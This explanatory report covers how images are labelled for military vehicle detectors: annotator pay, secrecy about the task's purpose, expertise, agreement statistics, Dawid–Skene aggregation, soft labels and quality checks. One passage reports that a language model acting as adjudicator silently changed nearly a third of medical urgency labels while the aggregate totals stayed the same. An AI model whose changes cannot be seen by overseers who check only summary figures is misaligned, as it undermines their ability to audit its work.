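In October 2026 the company had 150 employees in Virginia and had enlarged its headquarters, with more secure facilities, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). The article does not give the number of annotators among them. If NGA spent the full $708 million evenly over seven years, it would pay about $101 million a year, or $670,000 for each Virginia employee. So either NGA will spend far less than the ceiling, or the company will have to grow, pass much of the work to partners, or automate it.

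Edwards (2026) reports in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* that Enabled Intelligence took on the software company Seekr as a subcontractor in August 2026. Seekr will build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, to speed up both the labelling and the checks on it. Enabled Intelligence's annotators may then spend less time drawing boxes and more time judging boxes that a program has drawn.

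The only public evidence of the company's label quality seems to be its own figure. Newsroom America, drawing on a release from the county's economic development authority, reports about 95% accuracy and says the annotators complete geospatial training. It doesn't define accuracy, which could mean the share of boxes with the right class name, the share of objects that annotators found, or how often they agree with the company's own reviewers. A high average can also hide a systematic error, as with the canvas-covered trucks. Error rates for each class, measured by someone outside the company, would be much more informative.

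### Pay and turnover

Most experiments on pay come from crowd platforms, and their results conflict. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists studies in which higher pay improved quality, one in which it helped only up to a point, and several in which it made no difference.

Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, some workers were promised an extra dollar however well they did, and others were promised it only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers given either offer found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Some of the workers with no bonus were told that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents, and they found about 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others with no bonus.

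The researchers conclude that workers guess how good their work must be for the customer to accept it. In simplified form, a worker chooses the effort $e$ that gives the largest value of

$$p(e)\,B-c(e),$$

where $B$ is the money at stake, $p(e)$ is the worker's own estimate of the chance of getting it, and $c(e)$ is the cost in time and tedium. More effort is worthwhile as long as $p'(e)\,B>c'(e)$. A larger payment therefore raises effort. A guarantee lowers it, because $p$ no longer depends on how hard the person works. If effort does not improve the result, $p$ is flat again and extra money changes nothing. In further experiments, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only on tasks where workers who took longer did better.

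Annotators searching a drone frame for vehicles often find some on a second pass that they missed earlier, so low pay probably reduces recall first. But looking longer at a truck 20 pixels long adds no detail to help them decide whether it carries fuel, so a bonus would mostly make them guess more slowly.

Higher rates also have practical limits. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average, but one warned that very high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Actual earnings have been much lower. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) cites a mean of $3.13 an hour from a 2018 study. It argues, plausibly but without measuring it, that people who need rent money take badly paid tasks and do them badly.

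Salaried annotators are also under pressure to work fast. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars, along with managers and engineers. Annotators who met their daily target were given a higher one. Their contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average and offered little prospect of promotion. The interviews did not measure label quality, but raising the target whenever annotators reach it rewards them for spending less time looking for objects that are hard to see, such as half-hidden vehicles.

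The effect of turnover itself is less clear. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), which used 674 crowd workers to label videos, reports that workers improved as they learned the task. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) found the opposite among workers marking cells in medical images, whose accuracy was 14 percentage points lower once they had labelled more than ten images. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the workers who labelled the most were careless or in a hurry. Pay also fell with each image, from 10 cents for the first to 2 cents from the ninth onwards, which gave workers less reason to take care.

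Neither study examined what happens when staff leave after a year and take their unwritten labelling rules with them, which is probably the greater danger in defence. A replacement may label covered flatbeds differently, and the next version of the detector will then train on both conventions.

### Secrecy about the purpose

Chandler and Kapelner also ran the most direct test of secrecy. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to click on the centre of each cell in an image. They told one group that it was helping researchers find tumour cells. They told a second group only that it was labelling "objects of interest", and gave no reason for the task. They gave the third group no reason either, and told it that the researchers would throw its labels away.

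Knowing the purpose made people more willing to work. Of those who knew it, 80.6% labelled at least one image and 45.6% labelled five or more, compared with 76.2% and 37.1% of those given no reason. But accuracy, measured as the share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre, rose by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the American workers alone, it rose by 3.9 points, a borderline significant result. Telling people that their work was worthless lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

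On this evidence, a customer who hides the purpose loses some workers but not much accuracy. However, the task had a complete rule, and workers had to click on the centre of each dot whether or not they knew the dots were tumour cells. Knowing the purpose can also help workers fill gaps in the instructions, as in the earlier example of boxes for collision avoidance. Chandler and Kapelner tested only whether it motivates them. Where the gaps are large, secrecy could do more harm than their experiment suggests.

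Cancer research is also an unusually attractive purpose. If CrowdFlower's workers had learned that they were labelling images for the Pentagon, some would probably have left, as Kauffman did. A few might have stayed and deliberately labelled badly. Disclosing the purpose could therefore make a crowd smaller and less reliable, though the workers who remained would have chosen the job knowing what it was for.

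The ethical objection to keeping workers uninformed does not depend on the quality of their work. "Workers absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on," the sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept, particularly when the work is morally or politically controversial. A refugee who unknowingly helps an army that is fighting in his home country has a complaint even if every transcript is perfect. Platforms already screen workers by asking what devices they own, and Kauffman proposes that they also let people opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. That would protect workers without revealing any particular client, but it would not help an annotator decide how to handle an unclear edge.

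### Twenty-four students and the solar panels

*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024) tested whether experienced annotators label aerial photographs better than less experienced ones. In the study, 24 undergraduates at Ben-Gurion University in Israel searched for small solar panels around Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert and traced their outlines. The paper calls six of them experts because they had worked on professional annotation projects, for an average of 22 months. Most of the others had only basic training from an introductory course. Everyone received a detailed briefing on what the panels look like and what resembles them.

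Each pixel in the photographs covered 15 centimetres of ground. The students searched two areas with the same number of panels, a dense one of 0.15 square kilometres and a sparse one of 4 square kilometres. Half of the students worked independently, and the researchers combined their answers in teams of three by majority vote. The other half worked in chains, where each person corrected the previous one's work. The researchers scored the results against gold labels on which four specialists who knew the area had fully agreed. A panel counted as found if the student's outline covered more than 60% of it.

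Students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. For individuals, precision in finding panels was 0.05 higher than recall, and 0.09 higher in the sparse area. Students were highly confident about 84% of the objects they marked, which suggests they left out many doubtful ones. If military annotators do the same, their detectors will learn to miss vehicles that are hard to see. A manager could ask annotators to mark doubtful objects too, with a low confidence rating, and have somebody review those marks.

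Experience made no significant difference to precision or recall, in finding panels or in outlining them. The researchers conclude that training and some familiarity with aerial images are enough for this kind of work. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage. Suppose individual recall scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. Even if all 24 students enter the comparison, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

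$$0.10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{18}}\approx 0.047.$$

The difference would then be statistically significant only if the experienced students found about ten more panels in every hundred. An advantage of five in a hundred would matter to an army, but the study could easily have missed it.

The researchers also tried giving the experienced member of a team two votes. This did not significantly change how well teams found panels, but it lowered the precision of their outlines by 0.10. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause. However, the voting rule could produce much of the effect by itself. Let $E$ be the area that the experienced student outlines, and $A$ and $B$ the areas outlined by the other two. With one vote each, the team keeps every pixel that at least two people marked:

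$$M=(E\cap A)\cup(E\cap B)\cup(A\cap B).$$

With a double vote, the experienced student reaches the threshold of two alone, so the team keeps

$$W=E\cup(A\cap B).$$

$W$ contains everything in $M$, plus whatever only the experienced student marked. The double vote can therefore enlarge the team's outline but never shrink it, and any shadow that this student includes by mistake stays in. Giving a beginner the double vote would have enlarged the outlines in the same way. The result is a good reason not to use this voting rule, but weak evidence that experience makes people careless.

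### Where expertise could matter more

Solar panels in sharp photographs are easy for beginners to label. A panel is a dark rectangle, and after a short briefing anyone knows what to look for. The students only had to decide whether an object was a panel, not which of several similar types it was.

Radar images are much less familiar than photographs. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds its picture from the echoes. Metal corners show up as bright points, while smooth tarmac looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite. Tall objects seem to lean towards the sensor because the echo from the top arrives first. The same truck can look quite different after it turns a few degrees. A newcomer who reads such an image like a photograph will misread it, and is likely to make the same mistake each time. Labellers also need to know about weapons, since someone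 may see a large vehicle clearly and still not know which details distinguish a rocket launcher from a crane. Expertise is therefore likely to matter, although these examples don't show how much.

Civilian studies offer some evidence that expertise matters. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues cite research in which more educated volunteers were better at naming types of land cover in satellite images. The volunteers' accuracy also improved with training, sharper reference images and knowledge of the area. Another study they cite found that experts are often needed in urban areas to label ambiguous regions and the exact edges of objects. Outlines drawn on medical images also vary with the annotator's expertise.

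Years of experience are a poor guide to an annotator's skill. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (2019), a paper on interpreting aerial photographs, credits experts with knowledge and trained perception that novices lack, but reports no strong relationship between interpreters' fieldwork experience and their accuracy. It recommends training and local knowledge to avoid systematic errors. Some studies cited in *Quality Assured* found that crowds could match domain experts on safety-critical images. The need for expertise depends on the task, because a short briefing can teach people to recognise a solar panel but probably not to read a radar echo.

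Image quality also affects how accurately beginners label. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied 187 annotators, nearly all of them school pupils, who rated storm and fire damage to buildings after about seven minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of supervised practice. A committee later changed 25% of the first labels on images from crewed aircraft, where each pixel covered about 15 centimetres, and 37% of those on satellite images, where each pixel covered about 30 centimetres.

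When the committee changed the pupils' damage ratings, it mostly raised them on the aircraft images and lowered them on the satellite images. If the committee was right, the pupils tended to underrate damage in the former and overrate it in the latter, and a model trained on their labels could learn a different bias for each sensor. However, nobody checked the committee's labels on the ground, so its revisions do not prove that the pupils were wrong, and Manzini and colleagues did not compare pupils with experts. The two sets of images also covered different disasters and had mostly different annotators, so resolution may not be the only cause of the difference.

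Military managers choosing annotators should therefore test them on the actual sensor and classes instead of counting their years of service. Comparing NGA's analysts with trained contractors would take fairly little work. NGA could take radar images of friendly vehicles at known positions, so that the correct labels are certain, and have 20 analysts and 20 contractors label the same 200 frames. At a minute per frame, the labelling would take 133 hours in total. If scores varied as much as in the solar panel calculation, the test could detect a difference in recall of about 0.06.

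## Disagreement between annotators

NGA could check every label because the vehicles were friendly and their positions were known. For most military images, nobody knows the correct labels, so a team that wants to judge its labels gives the same frames to two or more annotators and compares their answers. When the answers differ, the team has to work out why before deciding what to put in the training data.

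### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are slips. An annotator clicks "bus" instead of "truck", or overlooks a car at the end of a long shift, and would probably give the right answer if shown the frame again.

Differences in skill produce more systematic disagreement. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), a handbook chapter sponsored by the US Army, describes a study of cautious phrases in medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia". Annotators with medical training thought these phrases expressed a higher likelihood of disease than other annotators did. Doctors write such records for other doctors, so the trained annotators were probably closer to the intended meaning. A majority vote among one doctor and several lay people would have favored the lay interpretation.

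Unclear definitions also cause annotators to disagree. Artstein describes a tactical questioning system in which users question a computer character. Three annotators matched each remark to a list of things the character could understand, or marked it "unknown". On 39% of the remarks, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether the remark matched anything on the list. Artstein suspects that nobody had clearly defined a good match. A longer list covered more remarks but did not help the annotators agree.

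Finally, the image may not contain the answer. In the aerial photographs that Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues used, some solar panels barely stood out from the ground, and a striped tarpaulin could look like one. Sharper photographs would resolve many such cases, but they would not show who owns an unmarked truck.

People do not always notice that an image or a sentence is ambiguous. In another study that Artstein cites, 18 annotators labelled one text and could mark passages as ambiguous. They marked some, but many more were found only because the annotators kept labelling them differently. Annotators given an "unsure" button will therefore flag only some of the ambiguous items.

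The right remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Training helps an annotator who confuses two kinds of launcher, but it can't help anyone identify the owner of an unmarked truck. When only two people label an object, a manager usually can't tell whether they disagree because one made a mistake or because the object is hard to label, but the pattern of disagreement among five people is more informative. If the same person always disagrees with the rest, skill or training is a likely cause, though that person may be the only one who is right. If the disagreements are concentrated between two classes, the definitions of those classes need work. If the best annotators still disagree after discussing a frame, it probably doesn't contain enough information to settle the label.

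### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Artstein, a text had about 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belonged to the passages that annotators were looking for. Two annotators who each picked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

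Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 vehicles into military and civilian:

| | Second annotator: military | Second annotator: civilian |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: military | 5 | 5 |
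| First annotator: civilian | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 vehicles, so their observed agreement ($A_o$) is 0.90. Each labels 10% of the vehicles military. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both say "military" 1% of the time ($0.1\times0.1$) and both say "civilian" 81% of the time ($0.9\times0.9$), so the agreement expected by chance ($A_e$) is 0.82. Kappa is therefore $0.08/0.18$, or 0.44. Computational linguists usually want at least 0.8, according to Artstein, though they sometimes accept less. With only 100 vehicles, the margin of error on this kappa is about 0.3 either way, which is too wide for a firm conclusion.

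Accurate annotators can have a low kappa when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators label vehicles as military or civilian, each is right 90% of the time on both classes, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of vehicles. If half the vehicles are military, their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it falls to 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* with a kappa slightly below zero, but they use the annotators' accuracy in place of their agreement in the calculation. A manager should therefore not compare kappas from a tank park and a city street as if they measured only skill.

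A high kappa can mislead too, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. The annotators who labelled every green truck as military would have had a kappa of 1. Artstein calls agreement necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Passonneau and Carpenter deny that it is necessary, because statistical methods can recover good labels from many inconsistent annotators. Artstein is right when each frame gets one annotator, because any unreliability goes straight into the data, while Passonneau and Carpenter are right when each frame gets ten, because some of it can cancel out.

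Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. A labelling project may have dozens, each of whom sees only some of the frames. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and tolerates missing answers. It is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between answers about the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone put all the answers in one pot and drew them out in pairs.

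Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, twelve items and five categories. Seven of the 48 possible answers are missing. One item has only a single answer, which cannot be compared with anything and drops out, leaving 40 answers. Within items, 20% of the weighted pairs disagree, so $D_o=0.20$. If $n_k$ of the $n$ answers fall in category $k$, the expected disagreement is

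$$D_e=1-\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which here is 0.78. Alpha is then 0.743. For the 100 vehicles above it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, which suits ordered grades such as light, moderate and severe damage. If the five categories in Krippendorff's example are treated as ranks, alpha rises to 0.815, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring ranks. But because alpha can be calculated with answers missing, it will go up if annotators skip the frames they find hard, even though the labels get no better.

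A single agreement figure for a whole dataset can hide a class on which annotators are guessing. Artstein describes four people who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Their alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The annotators could tell that direct answers were generally more coherent than evasive ones, and that easy distinction produced most of the overall agreement. Similarly, annotators who reliably separate tanks from cars could score well overall while guessing which trucks are military. A manager needs separate figures for each sensor and each difficult pair of classes.

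Kappa can't be applied directly to bounding boxes because it requires a list of items, and there is no list of all the places in a frame where two annotators both saw nothing. Teams can instead match the two sets of boxes, as they would when scoring a detector. If one annotator draws 50 boxes, the other draws 40, and 36 of them match, the agreement is $2\times36/(50+40)$, or 80%. Kappa or alpha can then measure how well the annotators agree on the classes of the matched boxes.

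### When majority vote fails

The usual way to settle a disagreement is to take the most common answer. Suppose three annotators work independently and each has probability $p$ of spotting a certain vehicle. At least two of them spot it with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

A majority vote among three independent annotators finds a vehicle 90% of the time if each annotator spots it 80% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each spots it 40% of the time. When each annotator spots the vehicle less than half the time, adding annotators makes the vote less likely to find it. At 40% each, a majority of five finds the vehicle 32% of the time, and a majority of eleven 25%.

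The vehicles left out of majority labels are the small, shaded and half-hidden ones. These are also the vehicles an enemy has tried to hide, so a detector trained on majority labels may learn to ignore the ones an analyst most wants to find.

A team could instead keep any vehicle that at least one of the three annotators marked. That would catch 78% of the difficult vehicles, but it would also keep more mistakes. If each annotator has a 5% chance of marking a particular shadow as a vehicle, the team would keep that mistake 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% under majority vote. Having other people review each mark that only one annotator made works better, because checking whether something is a vehicle is usually easier than finding it.

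Voting on an object's class fails because it gives a specialist in armoured vehicles the same weight as a beginner, so two beginners who share a misconception will outvote the specialist.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A manager could give the specialist more votes, but first needs to know how good each annotator is, and that seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew which version was true. Applied to vehicles, the method runs like this:

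1. Give each vehicle a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Treat those answers as true. Count how often each annotator says "military" when the vehicle is military and when it is civilian, and what share of all the vehicles is military.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each vehicle is military.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, so that a vehicle with a 70% chance of being military counts as 0.7 of a military vehicle and 0.3 of a civilian one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

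Step 3 is an application of Bayes's rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of vehicles that are military. For each annotator $j$, let $a_j$ be the probability of the answer that $j$ gave if the vehicle is military, and $b_j$ its probability if the vehicle is civilian. Then

$$P(\text{military})=\frac{\pi\prod_j a_j}{\pi\prod_j a_j+(1-\pi)\prod_j b_j}.$$

Suppose 10% of vehicles are military and three people have labelled a truck. The specialist says "military". She says this of 90% of military vehicles and only 2% of civilian ones. Her two colleagues say "civilian". They recognise only half of all military vehicles, and call 5% of civilian ones military. The two products are

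$$0.1\times0.9\times0.5\times0.5=0.0225$$

for a military truck and

$$0.9\times0.02\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.0162$$

for a civilian one. The probability that the truck is military is $0.0225/0.0387$, or about 58%, although the vote was two to one against.

The specialist's label outweighs those of her two colleagues because it is much stronger evidence. She is 45 times as likely to label a vehicle "military" when it is military as when it is civilian. Each colleague is only 1.9 times as likely to label a vehicle "civilian" when it is civilian as when it is military, because both often label military vehicles "civilian" too.

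Because the method estimates separate error rates for each class, it can also use annotators with a known bias. Someone who labels too many trucks "military" still provides information, especially when they label one "civilian". Passonneau and Carpenter show that an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the truth has no effect on the result. Even someone who deliberately gives the wrong answer every time is useful once the method has estimated that pattern, but with too many such annotators it can no longer distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

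Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The crowd's labels cost less than half as much as labels produced the conventional way by trained annotators, and each came with an estimate of its certainty. Artstein doubts that this proves the crowd's labels were better than the trained annotators', since no independent truth was available. He also notes that collecting so many answers per item is feasible only for tasks that need little training. It would also be impractical for an army that barely has enough security-cleared workers to label each frame once.

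Dawid–Skene can work with fewer answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed one class more often than they falsely reported it. With three answers per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Without the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. The simulated annotators had fixed error rates, as the method assumes, so gains with real annotators could be smaller.

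The method's main weakness is that it assumes annotators err independently given the true class. If the second colleague in the example above copies the first, their two answers should count as only one, and the probability that the truck is military should be 72%, not 58%.

Shared mistakes can do worse damage. For example, three annotators might label 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. All three correctly label the 900 civilian vehicles and 60 obvious military ones. The other 40 are military trucks in civilian paint, which only the specialist recognises. The method starts from the majority's answers, which class the 40 trucks as civilian. It then estimates that the specialist's two colleagues made no errors, and that the specialist mislabelled 40 of 940 civilian vehicles as military. These estimates fit the answers perfectly, so further rounds change nothing. The method assigns all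 40 trucks a 100% probability of being civilian, and rates the specialist, who labelled every vehicle correctly, as the least accurate of the three.

Such shared errors are common in practice. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a text collection in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names. Annotators who received the same bad instructions, or who can see each other's answers, will also err together. One refinement is to estimate a difficulty for each item as well as an ability for each annotator. In the GLAD model, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, an annotator of ability $\alpha_j$ labels item $i$ correctly with probability

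$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}},$$

where a higher $\beta_i$ means an easier item. As $\beta_i$ approaches zero, everyone is reduced to tossing a coin. This helps with blurred images, but a wrong rule that most annotators share will still look like the truth. Only outside evidence, such as a ground report on some of the repainted trucks, would vindicate the specialist.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that on safety ratings, where people can reasonably differ, the method treated annotators in the minority as incompetent and turned divided opinions into near-certainty. A truck does have one true owner, but if the image contains no sign of who that is, a confident label still trains the detector to make a distinction that the image does not support.

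### One answer or a record of the split

A team can ask a senior colleague to settle a disagreement, which is called adjudication, instead of calculating an answer. It can also keep a soft label that records the split, such as 70% military and 30% civilian. Using a single answer is still more common, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

Adjudication removes errors efficiently when the adjudicator knows more than the annotators. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a dataset of labels for online shopping in which an expert reviewed the 11.1% of labels that were in dispute. About two-thirds of these were wrong, compared with 2.4% of the undisputed ones. The review cut the estimated error rate for the whole dataset from 9.5% to 2.1%, but this assumes that the expert was always right. If the expert had been wrong on a fifth of the disputed labels, the final error rate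 would have been about 4.3%.

Teams rarely test that assumption. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, notes that adjudication usually happens once and is taken as final. In that study, some passages went to two adjudicators. A labelling team that did the same with a sample of disputed frames would learn how much its final labels depend on the adjudicator.

The adjudicator may also be a language model. In *AcuityBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged how urgently patients needed care in 217 cases that had divided physicians. When given the physicians' split, it changed its answer in 70 cases. Where the physicians clearly favoured one answer, it chose another 47% of the time. The number of cases at each level of urgency hardly changed, so a manager who checked only those totals would have missed the changes to nearly a third of the labels.

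The case for soft labels starts from images and texts on which good annotators go on disagreeing. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that their disagreement then often reflects real ambiguity, and that the spread of answers is itself the ground truth. A model can learn that spread directly. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators call a truck military and the model gives it a military score of $p$. The usual training penalty is

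$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, training pulls the score toward 0.7. If a majority vote first turns the 0.7 into 1, training pulls the score toward 1, and the model becomes confident about something that divided the people who taught it.

Recent experiments differ on how much this helps. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with unstated parts. Soft labels raised recall from 0.608 to 0.706 on the class that annotators disagreed about most, apparently because majority voting had relabelled many of those cases as "none". But the two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not account for the whole increase.

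By contrast, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that training on soft labels instead of majority labels brought no significant gain when annotators disagreed about whether a social media post was hateful or merely offensive. On these posts, the model scored 0.605 with soft labels and 0.595 with majority labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studied sexist comments in Arabic, found that soft labels had more effect on which comments a model and the annotators agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall. Its models were only slightly better than a simple word-counting method at identifying the comments that had divided annotators.

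Most of these experiments use text, and annotators' judgments of whether language is offensive differ in ways that their identifications of trucks should not. The closest evidence for drone video comes from ordinary photographs. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected at least eleven answers per object and found in preliminary tests that training on soft labels made detectors' confidence only slightly more accurate.

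There is better evidence that majority labels make confidence scores misleading. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, detections with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) shows that scores adjusted to fit majority labels can pass the usual test of calibration and still badly misstate how divided the annotators were. Adjusting the scores with just one annotator's answer per example remedied this as well as using everyone's.

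Majority voting can hide disagreement that single labels would preserve across a dataset. Suppose 70% of annotators would call each of 1,000 similar trucks military. If one randomly chosen person labels each truck, about 700 of the labels will be "military", matching the split among annotators. If eleven people vote on each truck and the team keeps only the majority label, about 920 will be "military". The team has paid for eleven times as many answers, but discarded the information they contained about disagreement.

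A third approach is to discard objects on which too few annotators agree. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) used agreement thresholds for galaxy images, partly because training on single labels is more direct. In drone video, this would remove many of the shaded and distant vehicles that the detector most needs to learn. If the team deletes the disputed boxes but keeps the frames, it must also mark those areas as ones to ignore.

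On this evidence, soft labels are more useful for representing doubt faithfully than for making a detector more accurate. Adjudication makes sense when someone can find the answer, for instance by checking the next frame, another sensor or a report from the ground. An adjudicator who looks at the same blurred image as everyone else adds a decision but no new evidence. In either case, the team should store each annotator's original answer, because it can later compute a majority, a Dawid–Skene estimate or a soft label from those answers but cannot reconstruct them from a final label.

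### What reaches the user

The truck from the Dawid–Skene example could enter the training data with any of several labels. Majority vote would label it civilian, and adjudication by the specialist would label it military. A soft label based on the votes would make it 33% military, and the Dawid–Skene estimate would make it 58%. After enough similar trucks, a detector trained on single answers will tend to show its user a box with one confident class name, while a detector trained on either percentage can show that the class is uncertain.

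Whether the doubt is useful depends on the decision. If missing a military vehicle is $M$ times as costly as a false alarm, it pays to flag a truck as military whenever its probability $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{1+M}.$$

An analyst searching for a hidden convoy might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so look at anything scored above 10%. An officer checking a possible target might consider a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, and so require a score above 90%. At a score of either 33% or 58%, the analyst should look at the truck and the officer should not accept it as a target. With a firm label, an annotator or adjudicator makes a single choice for both of them months earlier, based on their own sense of what is close enough.

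The percentages need careful explanation because a soft label of 33% means that a third of the annotators said "military", not that a third of such trucks are military. If all the annotators follow a bad rule that labels a truck military, the soft label is 100% even if the truck is civilian. The Dawid–Skene figure estimates the probability that the truck is military, but its accuracy depends on how well the annotators' error rates were estimated.

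Software can also hide a model's uncertainty from its users. If a display draws a box around every detection that scores above 50% but doesn't show the score, a truck at 58% looks the same as one at 99%. In the Maven Smart System, people who handle a targeting entry that began as a detection would also need to see its score.

For many disputed vehicles, a team can combine a firm label with a percentage. Annotators who disagree about whether a vehicle is military may all agree that it is a truck. If the class list separates vehicle type from military status, the detector can learn a firm label for "truck" and a soft label for "military" that reflects how the annotators split. The user can then see which part of the detector's report is in doubt.

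## Quality control and labels proposed by models

Comparing annotators' answers only works when several people have labelled the same object. On a large project, each frame usually goes to a single annotator, so managers need other checks. They can test annotators before they start, slip frames with known answers into their work, have a colleague review each frame, audit a sample of the finished labels, or run software to flag likely errors. When a model proposes the labels, their accuracy also depends heavily on how closely people check them before accepting them.

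### Entry tests and hidden gold labels

In an entry test, candidates label frames for which the team already has gold labels, which are answers that experts have carefully determined. The test screens out people who have misunderstood the instructions, along with many of the spammers on a crowd platform.

Short tests sort people badly, though. Suppose candidates must name at least 18 of 20 vehicles correctly. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% will pass 21% of the time, and someone whose true accuracy is 90% will fail 32% of the time. With 100 vehicles and a pass mark of 85, those figures drop to 13% and 4%. People also try hardest on test day. A good score is weak evidence of how they will work at the end of a long shift six months later, or on a class added after they start.

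Hidden gold labels address this problem. The manager mixes frames with known answers into the ordinary work without telling annotators which they are. Suppose each annotator gets 50 gold objects a week, and the manager looks into anyone who gets six or more wrong. An annotator with a steady error rate of 5% will trigger a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If the error rate rises to 20%, because of fatigue or a misread change in the instructions, the manager will notice within a week 95% of the time.

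Testing annotators with gold objects works less well for rare classes. If one vehicle in 200 is a rocket launcher and the manager picks gold objects at random, each annotator will see a gold launcher about once every four weeks. The manager can add more gold launchers, but annotators may then realise that a launcher usually means a test. They will also recognise gold frames they have seen before, so the team has to keep making new ones.

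Checking annotators against gold labels can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. If the experts wrongly believe that every green truck is military, an annotator who correctly labels one as civilian is marked wrong. Experts also disagree with each other about doubtful objects. Penquitt and colleagues, who relabelled four well-known image datasets, had three experts rate how likely each of about 200 objects per dataset was to belong to a given class, then sorted the ratings into "no", "maybe" and "clearly". A single expert's answer matched the average of all three only 72% to 83% of the time, although the two were never as far apart as "no" and "clearly". The sample contained an unusually large share of doubtful objects, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher. Even so, one expert's label for an unclear object, such as a blurred vehicle, is a poor standard for judging annotators.

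### Second review

In a second review, a colleague checks the annotator's finished frame. The reviewer will often catch a wrong class name or a loose box because these errors are visible on the screen. A missing object is harder to catch because no box marks it. The reviewer has to search the whole frame again, and the existing boxes make it look finished.

A more expensive option is for a second annotator to label the frame from scratch, so that someone can compare the two sets of boxes. The comparison also gives an estimate of how many objects both people missed. If the first annotator finds $n_1$ vehicles, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ vehicles appear in both sets, the estimated total is

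$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one annotator finds 80 vehicles, a second finds 70, and 60 of these are in both sets. The second annotator found 75% of the vehicles that the first one found, so they probably found about 75% of all the vehicles, which gives an estimated total of 93. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The two annotators found 90 different vehicles between them, so by this estimate they both missed about three. But this method assumes that they miss vehicles independently. A truck under a camouflage net is hard for both of them to see, so the real number of missing vehicles is usually higher.

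### Sample audits

Once a batch is finished, an auditor can estimate its error rate by rechecking a sample of the labels. For example, a batch of 10,000 vehicle labels might include 50 "rocket launcher" labels, 15 of which are wrong because the vehicles are cranes. If every other label is right, the batch is 99.85% accurate even though 30% of its "rocket launcher" labels are wrong.

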